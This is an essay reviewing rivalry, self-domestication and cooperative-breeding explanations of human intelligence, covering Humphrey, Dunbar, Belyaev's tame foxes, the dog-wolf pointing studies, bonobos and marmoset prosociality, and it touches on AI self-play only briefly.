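# Self-domestication and cooperative breeding as explanations of human intelligence, and what they imply for training AI

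## Rivalry as the first explanation of human intelligence, 1966 to 1992

Human brains are about three times the size of those of the other great apes and use a lot of energy, so biologists and psychologists have long asked what our ancestors gained from the extra tissue. One influential answer, which took shape between the 1960s and the early 1990s, is that primates, and humans most of all, became clever through rivalry within the group, because clever individuals got the better of their companions. According to newer, cooperation-first accounts, tolerance, shared care or joint work did more than rivalry to make human minds distinctive. Two of these accounts have grown into research programmes. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, humans became tamer, somewhat as dogs did, because selection within the species worked against hot-tempered individuals. According to the cooperative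 breeding hypothesis, humans became generous and attentive to other minds because mothers needed help to raise their children.

The dispute bears on AI training, where developers often make programs compete with copies of themselves and it is still unclear whether cooperative training would work better. Anyone applying the biology to AI should first know what the rivalry theorists argued, because their argument was less one-sided than its reputation suggests.

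### Clever apes with easy lives

Before the 1980s most researchers assumed that intelligence evolved for practical problems such as finding food, avoiding danger and making tools. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, recalls that this idea, applied to humans, was called "Man the tool maker", and that its supporters saw complex societies as a by-product of technical skill. In 1966 the primatologist Alison Jolly suggested the reverse, that the complexity of social living might have produced general intelligence. She studied lemurs, which live in highly social groups but seemed inept with objects.

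Nicholas Humphrey, a Cambridge psychologist, came to a similar view and learned of Jolly's paper only afterwards. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) notes that apes reason impressively in the laboratory, yet he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of inference on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little except eat, sleep and play. Even chimpanzees' fishing for termites with sticks looked more like habit than invention. A researcher who tried it could not work out by reasoning which probe to use or where to push it in, and had to learn by trial and error and by copying an experienced chimpanzee. If natural selection eliminates waste, apes should not be so much cleverer than their lives require.

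Humphrey answered that the hard problems in an ape's life come from dealing with other apes. Unlike a termite mound, a companion reacts, so the evidence an animal reasons from is ambiguous and changes as a result of its own actions. Humphrey compared this to chess, where accumulated knowledge is not enough and a player has to look ahead along a tree of possible moves and replies.

### How outwitting others feeds itself

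Humphrey's account begins with cooperation. Young apes learn how to feed themselves from older, more experienced animals, so selection favours a long childhood and groups in which several generations live together. Such a group needs tolerance and some unselfish sharing. But its sisters, cousins, aunts and grandparents have differing interests in scarce food and mates, so they quarrel. An animal does best if it can exploit the others without wrecking the group it depends on.

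From there the process sustains itself. An individual that inherits a slightly better ability to foresee what its companions will do wins more disputes and leaves more offspring, so the trait spreads. Because its rivals belong to the same breeding population, they too have the trait after some generations, and only a further improvement gives an advantage. Humphrey called this a "ratchet" and likened it to a self-winding watch. It continues without any change in the climate or food supply. In the tool-making explanation, by contrast, an animal that has mastered the local techniques gains little from being cleverer.

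Rivalry cannot raise intelligence forever, and Humphrey thought the likeliest limit was time, since social argument produces no food. An animal that spends its whole morning arguing must work at least twice as efficiently in the afternoon, and technical knowledge raises the return on labour that much only in some habitats. Humphrey guessed that the savanna was one of them, and that this is why the process went furthest in human ancestors.

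Humphrey knew that the evidence was thin. The paper contains an argument and some field impressions, but no measurements. In a postscript, Humphrey conceded that wolves (very social, perhaps not so clever) and orangutans (clever, not very social) look like exceptions, and that researchers had no agreed way of measuring either social complexity or intelligence. Humphrey also saw a flaw in the chess comparison. A chess player plays only to win, whereas social animals' selfishness is tempered by sympathy, which Humphrey defined as a tendency to identify with a partner and so to make the partner's goals partly one's own. Humphrey gave this idea only a paragraph and did not build on it, but it is close to what cooperation-first theorists later made central.

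The idea got its lasting name in 1988, when the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted the papers of Jolly and Humphrey with newer field studies in a book called *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They took the reference from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who had quoted Machiavelli to explain the alliances of chimpanzees. In one of their examples, a young monkey sees an adult monopolising good food and screams as though under attack. Its mother, who outranks the adult, drives the adult off, and the young monkey eats.

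The hypothesis covers cooperative behaviour as well as manipulation. Byrne points out that Machiavelli advised princes to be friendly, kind and generous for as long as it benefited them, and he counts friendship, reconciliation after fights and mutual help among the skills in question. The behaviour may be altruistic even though its eventual benefits are selfish. There was also never one agreed statement of the hypothesis. Whiten and Byrne (1997), in *Machiavellian intelligence*, admitted that the 1988 book contained no "single, clear definition" and described the name as a banner for a cluster of hypotheses. The dispute with cooperation-first accounts concerns the narrow version, in which primate and human intelligence evolved mainly to outwit, manipulate and form alliances against group members.

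That narrow version has a difficulty which has nothing to do with how pleasant monkeys are. A ratchet that needs only clever rivals in a stable group should turn in a great many species. Yet great apes, as Byrne notes, do not live in larger groups than monkeys do, and several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape. Apes nonetheless seem better at representing what another animal knows or wants. So the ratchet may explain how intelligence escalates once it has started, but something else has to explain why it ran so far in one lineage. (Researchers have since tested the rivalry hypothesis with simulations and comparisons of brain size, mostly after 2006.)

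### Dunbar's social brain

The anthropologist Robin Dunbar supplied the data that Humphrey had lacked. Dunbar (1992), in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, compared the volume of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, with group size and several measures of ecology. Relative neocortex volume correlated with group size but not with the ecological measures. Dunbar inferred that the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can keep track of. Beyond that number a group becomes unstable and starts to split, so a species can move into habitats that demand larger groups only if it evolves a larger neocortex.

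A year later Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, extended the line to people. Across 36 genera of primates the best fit was

log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log C,

where N is the mean group size and C is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The fit accounts for 76% of the variation in group size. In humans C is about 4.1, which gives a group of 148, with 95% confidence limits of 100 and 231. Dunbar then looked for human groups of that size and found them in clans and villages of hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, which averaged 148 in the nine societies with good counts.

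The match is less impressive than it sounds. The human ratio is about 50% above that of any other primate, so the prediction extrapolates well beyond the data. Other measures of brain size give predictions from 108 to 249. People in these societies also live in camps of about 38 and belong to tribes of about 1,150. Dunbar said openly that he was asking only whether any level of grouping fitted, which is an easier test to pass than predicting which level would fit.

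This social brain hypothesis differs from the Machiavellian one in that Dunbar attributes brain growth to the demands of keeping up relationships. Monkeys and apes do this by grooming, and an animal's main grooming partners form a small clique whose members protect one another from harassment by the rest of the group. Rivalry still matters, because it is why animals need these friends. Dunbar later put more weight on close relationships, and *Evolution in the social brain*, which he wrote with Shultz, suggests that the demands of intense pair-bonding may have been the critical trigger. The distinction between the hypotheses is not sharp, though, since Dunbar's *The social brain* treats the two names as labels for a single hypothesis.

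### What toddlers can do that apes cannot

Correlations between brains and group sizes don't show which mental skills humans have and apes lack. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) investigated this directly in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, giving the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children. The children were two and a half years old and had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. A human experimenter tested each subject individually on 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days.

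In the ten physical tasks, subjects tracked a hidden reward as its container moved, compared quantities, judged from a rattle where food was, or used a stick to reach a reward. In the six social tasks, they copied a demonstrated solution, used an adult's cues to find a reward, pointed, took account of whether the adult was paying attention, followed a gaze, or worked out what somebody was trying and failing to do. If humans had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both sets.

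| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind (reading others' aims and attention) | 65% | 40% | 36% |

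Chimpanzees matched the children on the physical half of the tests and did better at using a stick as a tool, scoring 74% to the children's 23%. On the social half, the children scored twice as high as either ape species. The largest gap was in learning from a demonstration.

Despite the overall equality on the physical tasks, children did better than both ape species on the three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as inferring from a noise where food was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans might be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. They answer the worry that a human tester puts apes at a disadvantage by noting that earlier studies with the same tasks found no sign that the tester's species mattered, and that the children were shyer than the apes. This seems a reasonable partial answer,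 though a year of practice at language surely helps a child to read an adult's signals.

None of the battery's six social tasks pits the subject against an opponent, so the results don't show whether toddlers would also do better in competition. The large human lead is in skills that work best when the other party means well. A child who looks where an adult's cue directs, for example, is trusting the adult to be helpful. Herrmann and colleagues also mention that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, which raises the possibility that taming an animal changes its social skills.

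### Two kinds of aggression, and some terms for cooperation

Rivalry can involve two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is impulsive, emotional violence in response to a threat or frustration, like a sudden fight over food. Proactive aggression is planned violence toward a goal, often coordinated and at low risk to the attackers, like an ambush. Wrangham (2018), in *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, argues that the two have different triggers, neural pathways and functions, and that humans, like chimpanzees but unlike bonobos, have a high propensity for proactive aggression. The self-domestication hypothesis concerns only reactive aggression, which its supporters think humans largely lost. An animal could therefore become much less prone to sudden fights and still be good at plotting against its rivals.

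In cooperative breeding, individuals other than the parents regularly help to carry, protect or feed the young. An allomother is anyone other than the mother who cares for an infant, including the father, although a father's help alone does not make a species a cooperative breeder. Humphrey had already discussed aunts and grandparents in 1976, but mainly as sources of knowledge and conflict.

Michael Tomasello, who worked on the toddler study, and other psychologists use the term shared intentionality for the ability and motivation to form joint goals and joint attention with others. Two people carrying a table have a joint goal: each wants them to move it together and knows that the other does too. Two animals that chase the same prey, each hoping to catch it, need not have a joint goal.

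### Three kinds of game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a more exact way to describe how far interests conflict. In the tables below, one player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose a low-ranking monkey hides food on the left or the right, and a high-ranking one has time to search only one side.

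| | Search left | Search right |
|---|---|---|
| **Hide left** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Hide right** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

If the hider chooses left with probability p, a searcher who looks left expects to gain 2p − 1, and one who looks right expects to gain 1 − 2p. Any habit that moves p away from one half lets the searcher gain on average, so the hider does best by being unpredictable.

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. For example, two foragers who have lost sight of each other gain only if they go to the same waterhole.

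| | Go north | Go south |
|---|---|---|
| **Go north** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Go south** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither player has any reason to deceive the other, yet they can fail. Here both want to be easy to read, unlike the hider.

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, a monkey might gain 3 points from being groomed and lose 1 by grooming a partner.

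| | Groom | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Groom** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Refuse** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Refusing to groom earns a monkey one point more than grooming, whatever its partner does. Two monkeys who both reason this way get nothing, when they could have had 2 each. *Trust and Cooperation* (Kuipers, 2022) uses this game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, to illustrate the conflict between individual and collective goals. Repeated meetings can make grooming the better choice. If each monkey grooms until the other refuses and then never again, refusing earns 3 once, while continuing to groom earns 2 at every meeting, so grooming is better as long as the chance of another meeting is at least one in three each time. This policy only works for animals that remember who did what, which is the kind of mental load Dunbar had in mind.

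Most of the social life Humphrey described is mixed-motive, although he compared it to chess, which is zero-sum. Self-play has been best suited to games like chess. It means training an agent, here a computer program that learns by acting, against or alongside copies or past versions of itself. The opponent improves whenever the learner does, so in a competitive game each gain makes the next one harder to get, much as in Humphrey's ratchet.

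## Tame foxes, dogs and bonobos, 1959 to 2012

Humphrey's ratchet does not easily explain why dogs outdo chimpanzees on social tasks, because wolves, the dog's closest relatives, also live in groups with rivals. A different explanation came from a breeding experiment on Siberian fur foxes. The experiment's founder wanted to know why domestic animals resemble one another.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

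Domestic mammals tend to share features that their wild relatives lack. Many have white patches, floppy ears, curled tails or wavy hair, and many can breed at any time of year. Biologists call these traits, together with tameness and a shorter face, the domestication syndrome. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev suspected a single cause, and his collaborator Lyudmila Trut explains his reasoning in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). He thought that tolerance of people mattered most when animals began living with humans, and that the genes behind it act through hormones and brain chemistry, which also steer the growth of the embryo. People who bred only for tameness would therefore have changed their animals' ears, coats and breeding seasons without meaning to.

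Belyaev began to test the idea in 1959, at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk. He started with 130 foxes, 30 of them male. Most came from an Estonian fur farm, where captivity had already made foxes somewhat tamer than wild ones. The review *Human Social Evolution* reports that most farm foxes still met a gloved hand with aggression, fear or both, and that only a few explored it. Belyaev picked founders that avoided people least, according to the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project*.

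Trut describes the test. When a pup is a month old, an experimenter offers it food by hand while trying to stroke and handle it. Each pup goes through this twice, once in a cage and once loose in an enclosure with other pups, where it can choose between the person and its companions. The experimenters repeat the test every month until the pup is six or seven months old. Soon afterwards, when it reaches sexual maturity, they assign it to a class:

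- Class III foxes flee, or bite when someone strokes them.
- Class II foxes allow petting but show no friendliness.
- Class I foxes wag their tails and whine.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", whimper for attention and sniff and lick the experimenters as dogs do. The team had to add this class in the sixth generation.

Only the tamest foxes breed, which by the 1990s meant at most 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The foxes receive no training and only brief, timed contact with people, so any lasting change in the population should come from their genes. Elite foxes made up 18% of the pups in the tenth generation and 35% in the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and about 45,000 foxes, they made up 70 to 80% of the population.

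For comparison, the researchers also kept a control line of foxes bred without regard to how they responded to people, as the anthropologist Brian Hare explains in *Survival of the Friendliest* (2017). They bred another line to preserve aggressive behaviour, because even ordinary farm foxes become somewhat tamer when farmers favour animals that are easy to handle. The team found evidence that the differences are partly genetic by giving newborn pups to foster mothers and transplanting embryos between vixens of different temperament. Trut estimates that genes account for about 35% of the variation in foxes' defensive reactions to people.

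Tame foxes first show fear of unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks for ordinary farm foxes, so they have longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of corticosteroids, hormones that help an animal cope with stress, was slightly more than half that of a control group, and by 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. Their brains also contained more serotonin, a chemical that inhibits aggression.

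White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails, then shorter legs and tails after 15 to 20 generations. These physical changes became famous, but most occurred in no more than a few foxes per hundred, and some in only a few per ten thousand. On average, snouts also became shorter and wider, and males' skulls became more like females'. Tame vixens had, on average, one more pup per litter. A few mated out of season, but no pup from such a mating survived to adulthood.

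Trut considered whether strong selection on any complicated trait might upset development in this way. She argued that the new traits would then depend on which mutations the founders carried, whereas very different domestic animals show similar new traits. Later critics have questioned how similar domestic species are, which weakens her argument if they are right but doesn't affect the results on behaviour.

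### Dogs and a pointing hand

If breeding for tameness can alter hormones and development, it might also alter how an animal deals with other minds. Hare, Tomasello and two colleagues reported tentative evidence of this in 2002. In their task, an experimenter hides food in one of two opaque containers, then points at, looks at or marks the right one. The animal gets one choice per trial. Most primates do no better than chance, and those that succeed typically need dozens of trials. The researchers made four comparisons.

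| Animals | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 dogs and 11 chimpanzees | Use a person's reach, gaze and marker to find food | 9 dogs and 2 chimpanzees succeeded |
| 7 dogs and 7 wolves, all raised by people | Use pointing, with or without gaze and tapping | Every dog beat chance on at least one cue; no single wolf did on any |
| 5 dogs and 5 wolves | Remember where they saw food go | No difference |
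| 32 puppies aged 9 to 26 weeks | Use gaze, with or without pointing | Age and contact with people made no difference |

If dogs had inherited the skill from wolves, the wolves should have shown it. If dogs learned it from living with people, older puppies should have done better than younger ones, and puppies that lived with families should have done better than kennel puppies that saw people for a few minutes a day. Neither prediction held, so Hare and colleagues concluded that dogs had acquired the skill during domestication. But they tested only seven wolves, and as a group the wolves did beat chance when the experimenter both looked and pointed, so the difference between wolves and dogs was one of degree.

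### Fox kits that follow a finger

Domestication could have produced dogs' skill at understanding human gestures in two ways. People might have kept the dogs that understood them best, or they might have kept the calmest dogs and got the understanding as a by-product. Nobody can check what early dog keepers selected for. The Siberian foxes offered a clearer case, because their breeders had selected for tameness alone and had never tested whether a fox understood gestures.

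Hare, Trut, Wrangham and others therefore tested fox kits, and published the results in 2005. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes the experiments. First, 11 tame kits and 11 dog puppies, all two to four months old, chose between two bowls while an experimenter pointed and gazed at the one with food in it. Over 18 trials each, the kits and the puppies did equally well, far above chance. Kits that saw no gesture could not reliably find the food, so smell alone did not explain the result. In a comparison of tame and control kits, both groups followed the gesture more often than chance, but the tame kits did so significantly more often.

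In another pair of experiments, an experimenter touched one of two toys in front of 17 tame and 17 control kits. The tame kits then went for that toy more often than chance, and the control kits did not. When an object seemed to move the toy, with no human hand involved, the two groups did not differ. The control kits preferred a toy that the object had moved over one that a person had handled.

The control kits could also follow a pointing finger, though less well, and they seemed put off by things a person had touched. Selection for tameness had evidently removed this reluctance, but it is less clear that it had added an ability. Hare told Smithsonian Magazine that the tame foxes "hadn't been selected to be smarter". *Animal Evolution* (2005), a commentary on the study, said the result raised questions for theories of how cognition evolves. It does so particularly for the rivalry theory,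 in which social skill spreads because it directly benefits the animal that has it.

### The emotional reactivity hypothesis

*Human-like social skills in dogs?* (Hare and Tomasello, 2005) generalised this into the emotional reactivity hypothesis, which it applied to dogs and, more tentatively, to people. According to the hypothesis, animals can have social abilities that they don't use because fear or aggression gets in the way. When selection makes them calmer, they become more tolerant of others and start using these abilities in new situations. Individuals then differ in how well they use them, and selection can start to favour the better ones. On this view, humans evolved tolerance first, which then allowed them to evolve the cooperative communication that toddlers are so good at.

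Humphrey argued that cleverness was useful because companions were also rivals. Hare and Tomasello argued that cleverness is of little use to animals that can't tolerate being near one another, because they can't share what they gain by working together. But the later stage of their account is still ordinary selection for social skill, with all its demands on brain tissue and time. Their hypothesis may explain what started the process, but not why it went so much further in humans than in dogs.

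Animals can become domesticated without a human breeder. Hare thinks this happened with the first dogs, when wolves calm enough to scavenge food scraps and faeces around human settlements left more offspring than nervous ones. He expects this process, called self-domestication, to produce the same traits as deliberate breeding.

Hare also cites 2011 work by Henry Wellman and colleagues, who observed children's temperament and later tested whether they understood that another person can hold a false belief. The least aggressive and most socially reserved children understood this earliest. Hare counts the result as support for the hypothesis. The finding on aggression does support it, but the finding on reserve is harder to reconcile with it, because reserved children hang back from people while the tame foxes rush towards them.

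### Two apes and one rope

Researchers could study tolerance separately from intelligence in chimpanzees. In 2006, Alicia Melis, Hare and Tomasello used a task in which two apes must pull the two ends of a rope at the same time to bring in a board of food that is out of reach. If one pulls alone, the rope comes loose. Chimpanzees understand such problems. Hare recounts that they know when they need help and which potential helper is more skilled.

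Hare reports that only a small minority of the chimpanzee pairs in a group were tolerant enough to work together for food they could easily share. No pair managed it when the rewards called for active sharing or turn-taking. The task is a mixed-motive game, since both animals want the board to move and each wants the food on it. A low-ranking chimpanzee that expects to get nothing has no reason to pull, so a greedy partner gets nothing either. Hare thinks chimpanzees can't hold back their intolerance even when they know they can't solve the problem alone.

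In 2007, Hare and colleagues gave the same kind of problem to bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. They put four pieces of apple in one place, where either animal could easily have taken them all. Bonobos with no experience of the task still pulled together and, on average, split the food in half, while even the most practised chimpanzees failed. Bonobos use play and sex to calm the tension that food creates. The comparison is good evidence that temperament can limit cooperation between animals of similar intelligence. However, it rests on captive apes, and Hare acknowledges that a 2010 study by Jaeggi and colleagues gives a less favourable picture of how bonobos share food.

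### Did bonobos domesticate themselves?

Wrangham and David Pilbeam had suggested in 2002 that bonobos might be a self-domesticated ape, and Hare, Victoria Wobber and Wrangham developed the idea in 2012. In their account, bonobos have richer and more predictable food than chimpanzees do, which allows unrelated females to form bonds and together drive off a male who attacks one of them or threatens the young. Female chimpanzees rarely support each other in this way. Once male bonobos could no longer coerce females, the females could choose less aggressive mates, who then fathered more offspring.

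This would explain much of how male bonobos behave. Unlike male chimpanzees, they don't coerce females or kill infants, and they gain access to mates through their mothers' rank rather than alliances with other males. Later counts of male aggression have complicated this peaceful picture. Hare, Wobber and Wrangham also predicted that, if selection against aggression brings the domestication syndrome with it, bonobos should differ from chimpanzees in other traits, roughly as dogs differ from wolves and tame foxes from control foxes. Hare's 2017 review compares the three pairs.

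| Trait | Dogs, compared with wolves | Tame foxes, compared with control foxes | Bonobos, compared with chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Less intense, even in feral dogs | None towards people | Less intense, within and between groups |
| Response to stress | Muted around people | Less corticosteroid, more serotonin | More passive coping |
| Body | Smaller braincase, white patches | More feminine skull, white patches | Smaller braincase, more feminine face, pale lips and tail tufts |
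| Development | Longer period for bonding with people | Longer period for bonding with people | Some skills mature late; adults keep playing |
| Social skill | More sensitive to human cues | More sensitive to human cues | More attention to eyes, more flexible cooperation |

Before two male bonobos enter a room with food in it, their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rise and they seek reassurance from each other. In male chimpanzees testosterone rises instead, which prepares them to compete. Parts of the bonobo amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and aggression, have twice the density of serotonin-carrying fibres found in chimpanzees.

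Hare and his co-authors are too generous in regarding the support for the hypothesis as overwhelming. Bonobos are no better than chimpanzees at using human gestures to find food, the skill in which dogs and tame foxes had stood out. Hare suggests that poor self-control holds bonobos back. The differences between bonobos and chimpanzees also don't show which species changed. If their common ancestor was as mild as a bonobo, chimpanzees became fiercer and bonobos did not domesticate themselves. Nor are bonobos a close model for people, because male bonobos don't patrol borders or raid their neighbours, whereas humans, as Wrangham argues, kept their capacity for planned violence.

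### What wolves can do

Udell, Dorey and Wynne objected in 2008 that Hare's team, in its 2002 comparison of dogs and wolves, had tested the two under different conditions. When they used the same conditions for both, wolves could even outperform dogs, according to *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences* (Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne, 2022). Bats, elephants, pigs and goats can also follow human gestures if people socialise them early. In another experiment, hand-raised wolf pups only eight weeks old cooperated with a stranger without any training. On this reading, dogs inherited the capacity from wolves, and an animal's upbringing largely determines whether it shows. Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about emotional attachment to people in *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation*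 (2022).

Hannah Salomons, Hare and colleagues answered in 2021 with a much larger comparison, of 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies. From the age of 10 or 11 days, the wolves spent 12 or 24 hours a day with human carers. The dogs stayed with their mothers at first and saw people mainly during routine care. The dogs still followed pointing better than the wolves did, and the researchers took this as support for a specialised skill that emerges early.

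But 18 of the 31 dogs in the pointing test had already moved in with human families. Hansen Wheat and colleagues reanalysed the data with the dogs split by age. Among dogs older than nine weeks, the odds of following a point were about 2.9 times those of the wolves. Among younger dogs, which still lived with their litters, the odds were about 1.5 times those of the wolves, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate for the younger dogs is so imprecise that it fits anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage as large as that of the older dogs.

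Hansen Wheat and colleagues also found that the dog puppies were about 30 times as willing as the wolves to approach a strange person. Another 12 wolves had been too nervous to test at all. A statistical model based only on this boldness predicted point-following about as well as one based only on species (they scored 404.25 and 404.75, where lower is better). The researchers conclude that the results can be explained without crediting dogs with superior communicative skills. However, most of the bold puppies were dogs, so the similar scores do not favour boldness over species as the explanation.

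Their reading weakens the 2002 conclusion more than it weakens the emotional reactivity hypothesis. If dogs differ from wolves mainly in their readiness to approach a stranger, calmness lets them use an ability that wolves also have, much as it did for the fox kits. But that would cast doubt on the further claim that selection then improved the ability itself.

Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Response to Hansen Wheat et al*, replied that additional analysis further supported an early advantage for dogs over wolves that had spent more time with people than the dogs had. Kyle Smith, who co-wrote that reply, still treats the question as unsettled. Smith (2026), in *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs*, notes that researchers disagree even about reanalyses of the same data, and adds that matching the animals' upbringings may not make the comparison fair. Wolves go through their critical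 period for forming social bonds at a younger age than dogs, and for the first half of it they can smell but not yet see or hear. Dogs have all their senses throughout theirs, so the same hours of human care can't give the two species the same experience.

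## Shared infant care as an explanation of human minds, 2005 to 2026

Wolf packs raise their pups together, and older siblings help bring food to the den. A chimpanzee, gorilla or orangutan mother raises each infant largely by herself, while human mothers almost everywhere share the work with relatives and neighbours. Several anthropologists think this difference in child care, more than any change in temperament, led human minds to develop differently from those of other great apes.

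The shared-care explanation starts from how much food a human child needs. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, an anthropologist at the University of California, Davis, estimates that raising a child until it can feed itself takes about 13 million calories. Over 18 years, that is about 2,000 a day, far more than a foraging mother can supply on top of her own needs. Despite this, women in hunter-gatherer societies have a baby every three to four years on average, compared with a little over four years for gorillas, five to six for chimpanzees and about eight for orangutans. Young apes find their own food once they are weaned, but a four-year-old human still has years of dependence ahead when the next baby arrives.

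Other people must therefore supply some of the food, which makes humans cooperative breeders. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (Hrdy and Burkart, 2020) reports that about 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammals breed this way. Among primates, only humans and callitrichids (marmosets and tamarins, which are small American monkeys) have carers other than the parents who feed the young extensively.

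According to the cooperative breeding hypothesis, our ancestors began sharing infant care perhaps by two million years ago, and this changed how they dealt with one another's minds. Hrdy wrote mostly about its effect on infants, and the Zurich anthropologists Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik about its effect on helpers. Either claim could be right without the other, so the evidence for each needs separate treatment.

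### Babies who had to win their carers

A baby chimpanzee can rely on its mother. *Primate Sociality to Human Cooperation* (Hawkes, 2013) describes six mothers that Frans Plooij observed at Gombe in Tanzania. Each infant stayed on its mother's body for the first three months, and at eight months still spent 80 to 90% of its time touching her. Some ape mothers carry a dead infant for days.

Hrdy argues that mothers who relied on help did better if, instead of showing this kind of devotion, they considered how much support they had and how likely the baby was to live, because every child a mother kept competed with its siblings for food. A baby had to win over its mother, then the people she left it with. Hrdy and Burkart use the term "ingratiating behaviours" for anything an infant does that raises its chances of receiving care and food.

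The change would have begun within infants' lifetimes, before any genes changed. A baby passed among several carers gets attention or a treat when it smiles or calls in a way that appeals to them, so it learns to watch their faces and guess what they like. Hrdy and Burkart think an ape infant raised this way would start using social abilities that an infant clinging to one mother has but doesn't use. Once infants were using these abilities, some could be better at them than others. The better ones would have survived more often, and over many generations the ability itself would have improved. Hare and Tomasello's emotional reactivity hypothesis has the same two stages, but in it calmness, rather than the need to attract carers, brings the unused abilities into use.

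Several features of human babies fit this account. At birth, 10 to 14% of their weight is fat, compared with 3 to 4% in chimpanzees, and brain scans suggest that women who have never had children find plump, healthy-looking babies more rewarding to look at. Hrdy and Burkart suspect that fat first helped newborns keep warm and fuel their brains, and later signalled that a baby was worth caring for. Babies also bond readily with several people. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers of Central Africa, Courtney Meehan counted an average of six attachment figures per infant. Nobody knows whether ape infants could also bond with several caregivers, because they almost never get the chance.

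The closest thing to an experimental test of this explanation comes from marmosets. Their infants babble in long strings of jumbled adult calls, most of all around weaning, when they most need helpers to feed them. Babbling is risky because predators can hear it, but adults approach babbling infants more often. Asif Ghazanfar's team separated marmoset twins from their parents for 40 minutes a day during their first two months and played them recordings of parental calls, replying more reliably to one twin's calls than to the other's. The twin that received more reliable replies progressed faster from infant noises to adult calls.

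This result supports the developmental half of the argument because it shows that a carer's response can shape how an infant communicates. It can't show that human infants who were better at charming people once survived more often, and Hrdy and Burkart admit that their reconstruction is inevitably speculative.

In their account, the carers cooperate, but the babies compete with their siblings and cousins for a limited supply of care. Once every baby is charming, only a more charming one gains an advantage. This is the same ratchet Humphrey described, except that his apes gained by outwitting companions who resisted, whereas babies gain by being easy to understand and pleasant to help.

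### Helpers who give without being asked

In 2009 Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik argued in *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution* that the demands of providing care favoured proactive prosociality, which means helping or giving without being asked and without immediate return. They distinguished it sharply from tolerance, in which an ape lets another take its food without necessarily wanting the other to have it.

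Marmosets behave as though they want to help raise the group's young. Mothers usually bear twins and conceive again almost at once, so they are often pregnant and nursing at the same time, and everyone else in the group carries the infants and feeds them after weaning. An adult that finds good food may hold it out, give a food call and wait for the young to come and get it. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that captive group members may share up to 80% of the food they obtain in food-sharing tests.

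In 2007 Burkart, van Schaik and two economists tested whether marmosets would also give food to other adults. A marmoset could pull a tray that delivered food to a neighbouring compartment but none to itself. The marmosets pulled more often when another marmoset was in that compartment than when it was empty. They gave as readily to unrelated animals as to relatives, did not favour their preferred companions, and did not wait for the recipient to beg. Burkart and colleagues compared this result with similar experiments on other primates.

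| Species | Who looks after the young | Unprompted giving in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Common marmosets | The whole group | Yes, even at some cost to the giver |
| Cotton-top tamarins | The whole group | Yes in some experiments, no in another |
| Capuchin monkeys | The mother, with some carrying and nursing by others | Some, but it stops when rewards are unequal |
| Chimpanzees | The mother | None where food is involved |
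| Macaques | The mother | None |

Marmosets are less clever than apes. Compared with their closest independently breeding relatives, capuchins and squirrel monkeys, marmosets and tamarins did better at social learning, understanding gaze and solving problems together, but worse on tasks with no social element. Burkart and colleagues attribute this to motivation. A monkey that can sit close to another and watch it without provoking an attack will learn more from it, even if it has no special ability to learn.

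On this account, shared intentionality came from combining an ape's understanding of others with a marmoset's generosity, and only the human lineage ever had both. Apes know something of what others see and intend, but they use that knowledge mostly when competing. They point, and use the symbols that people teach them, mainly to ask for things. A chimpanzee that wanted others to do well could use the same knowledge to tell them where the food is, to teach them, or to form a joint goal with them. Some AI researchers have since proposed giving machines caregiving motives, which would be a deliberate attempt at the same combination.

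Burkart and colleagues also argue that domestication only amplified social skills that shared care had already produced in the ancestors of tame foxes and dogs. Both species descend from cooperative breeders, they say, and domestication has not produced comparable skills in animals whose ancestors bred otherwise. This was a fair point in 2009, but it looks weaker now that experimenters have found that pigs and goats follow human gestures, since neither species is known for helpers that feed other animals' young.

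### Fifteen species on one test

The results in the table above are hard to compare because different laboratories used different equipment, and a chimpanzee that fails one version of a task might pass another. Burkart and a large group of collaborators addressed this in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* (2014) by giving essentially the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans.

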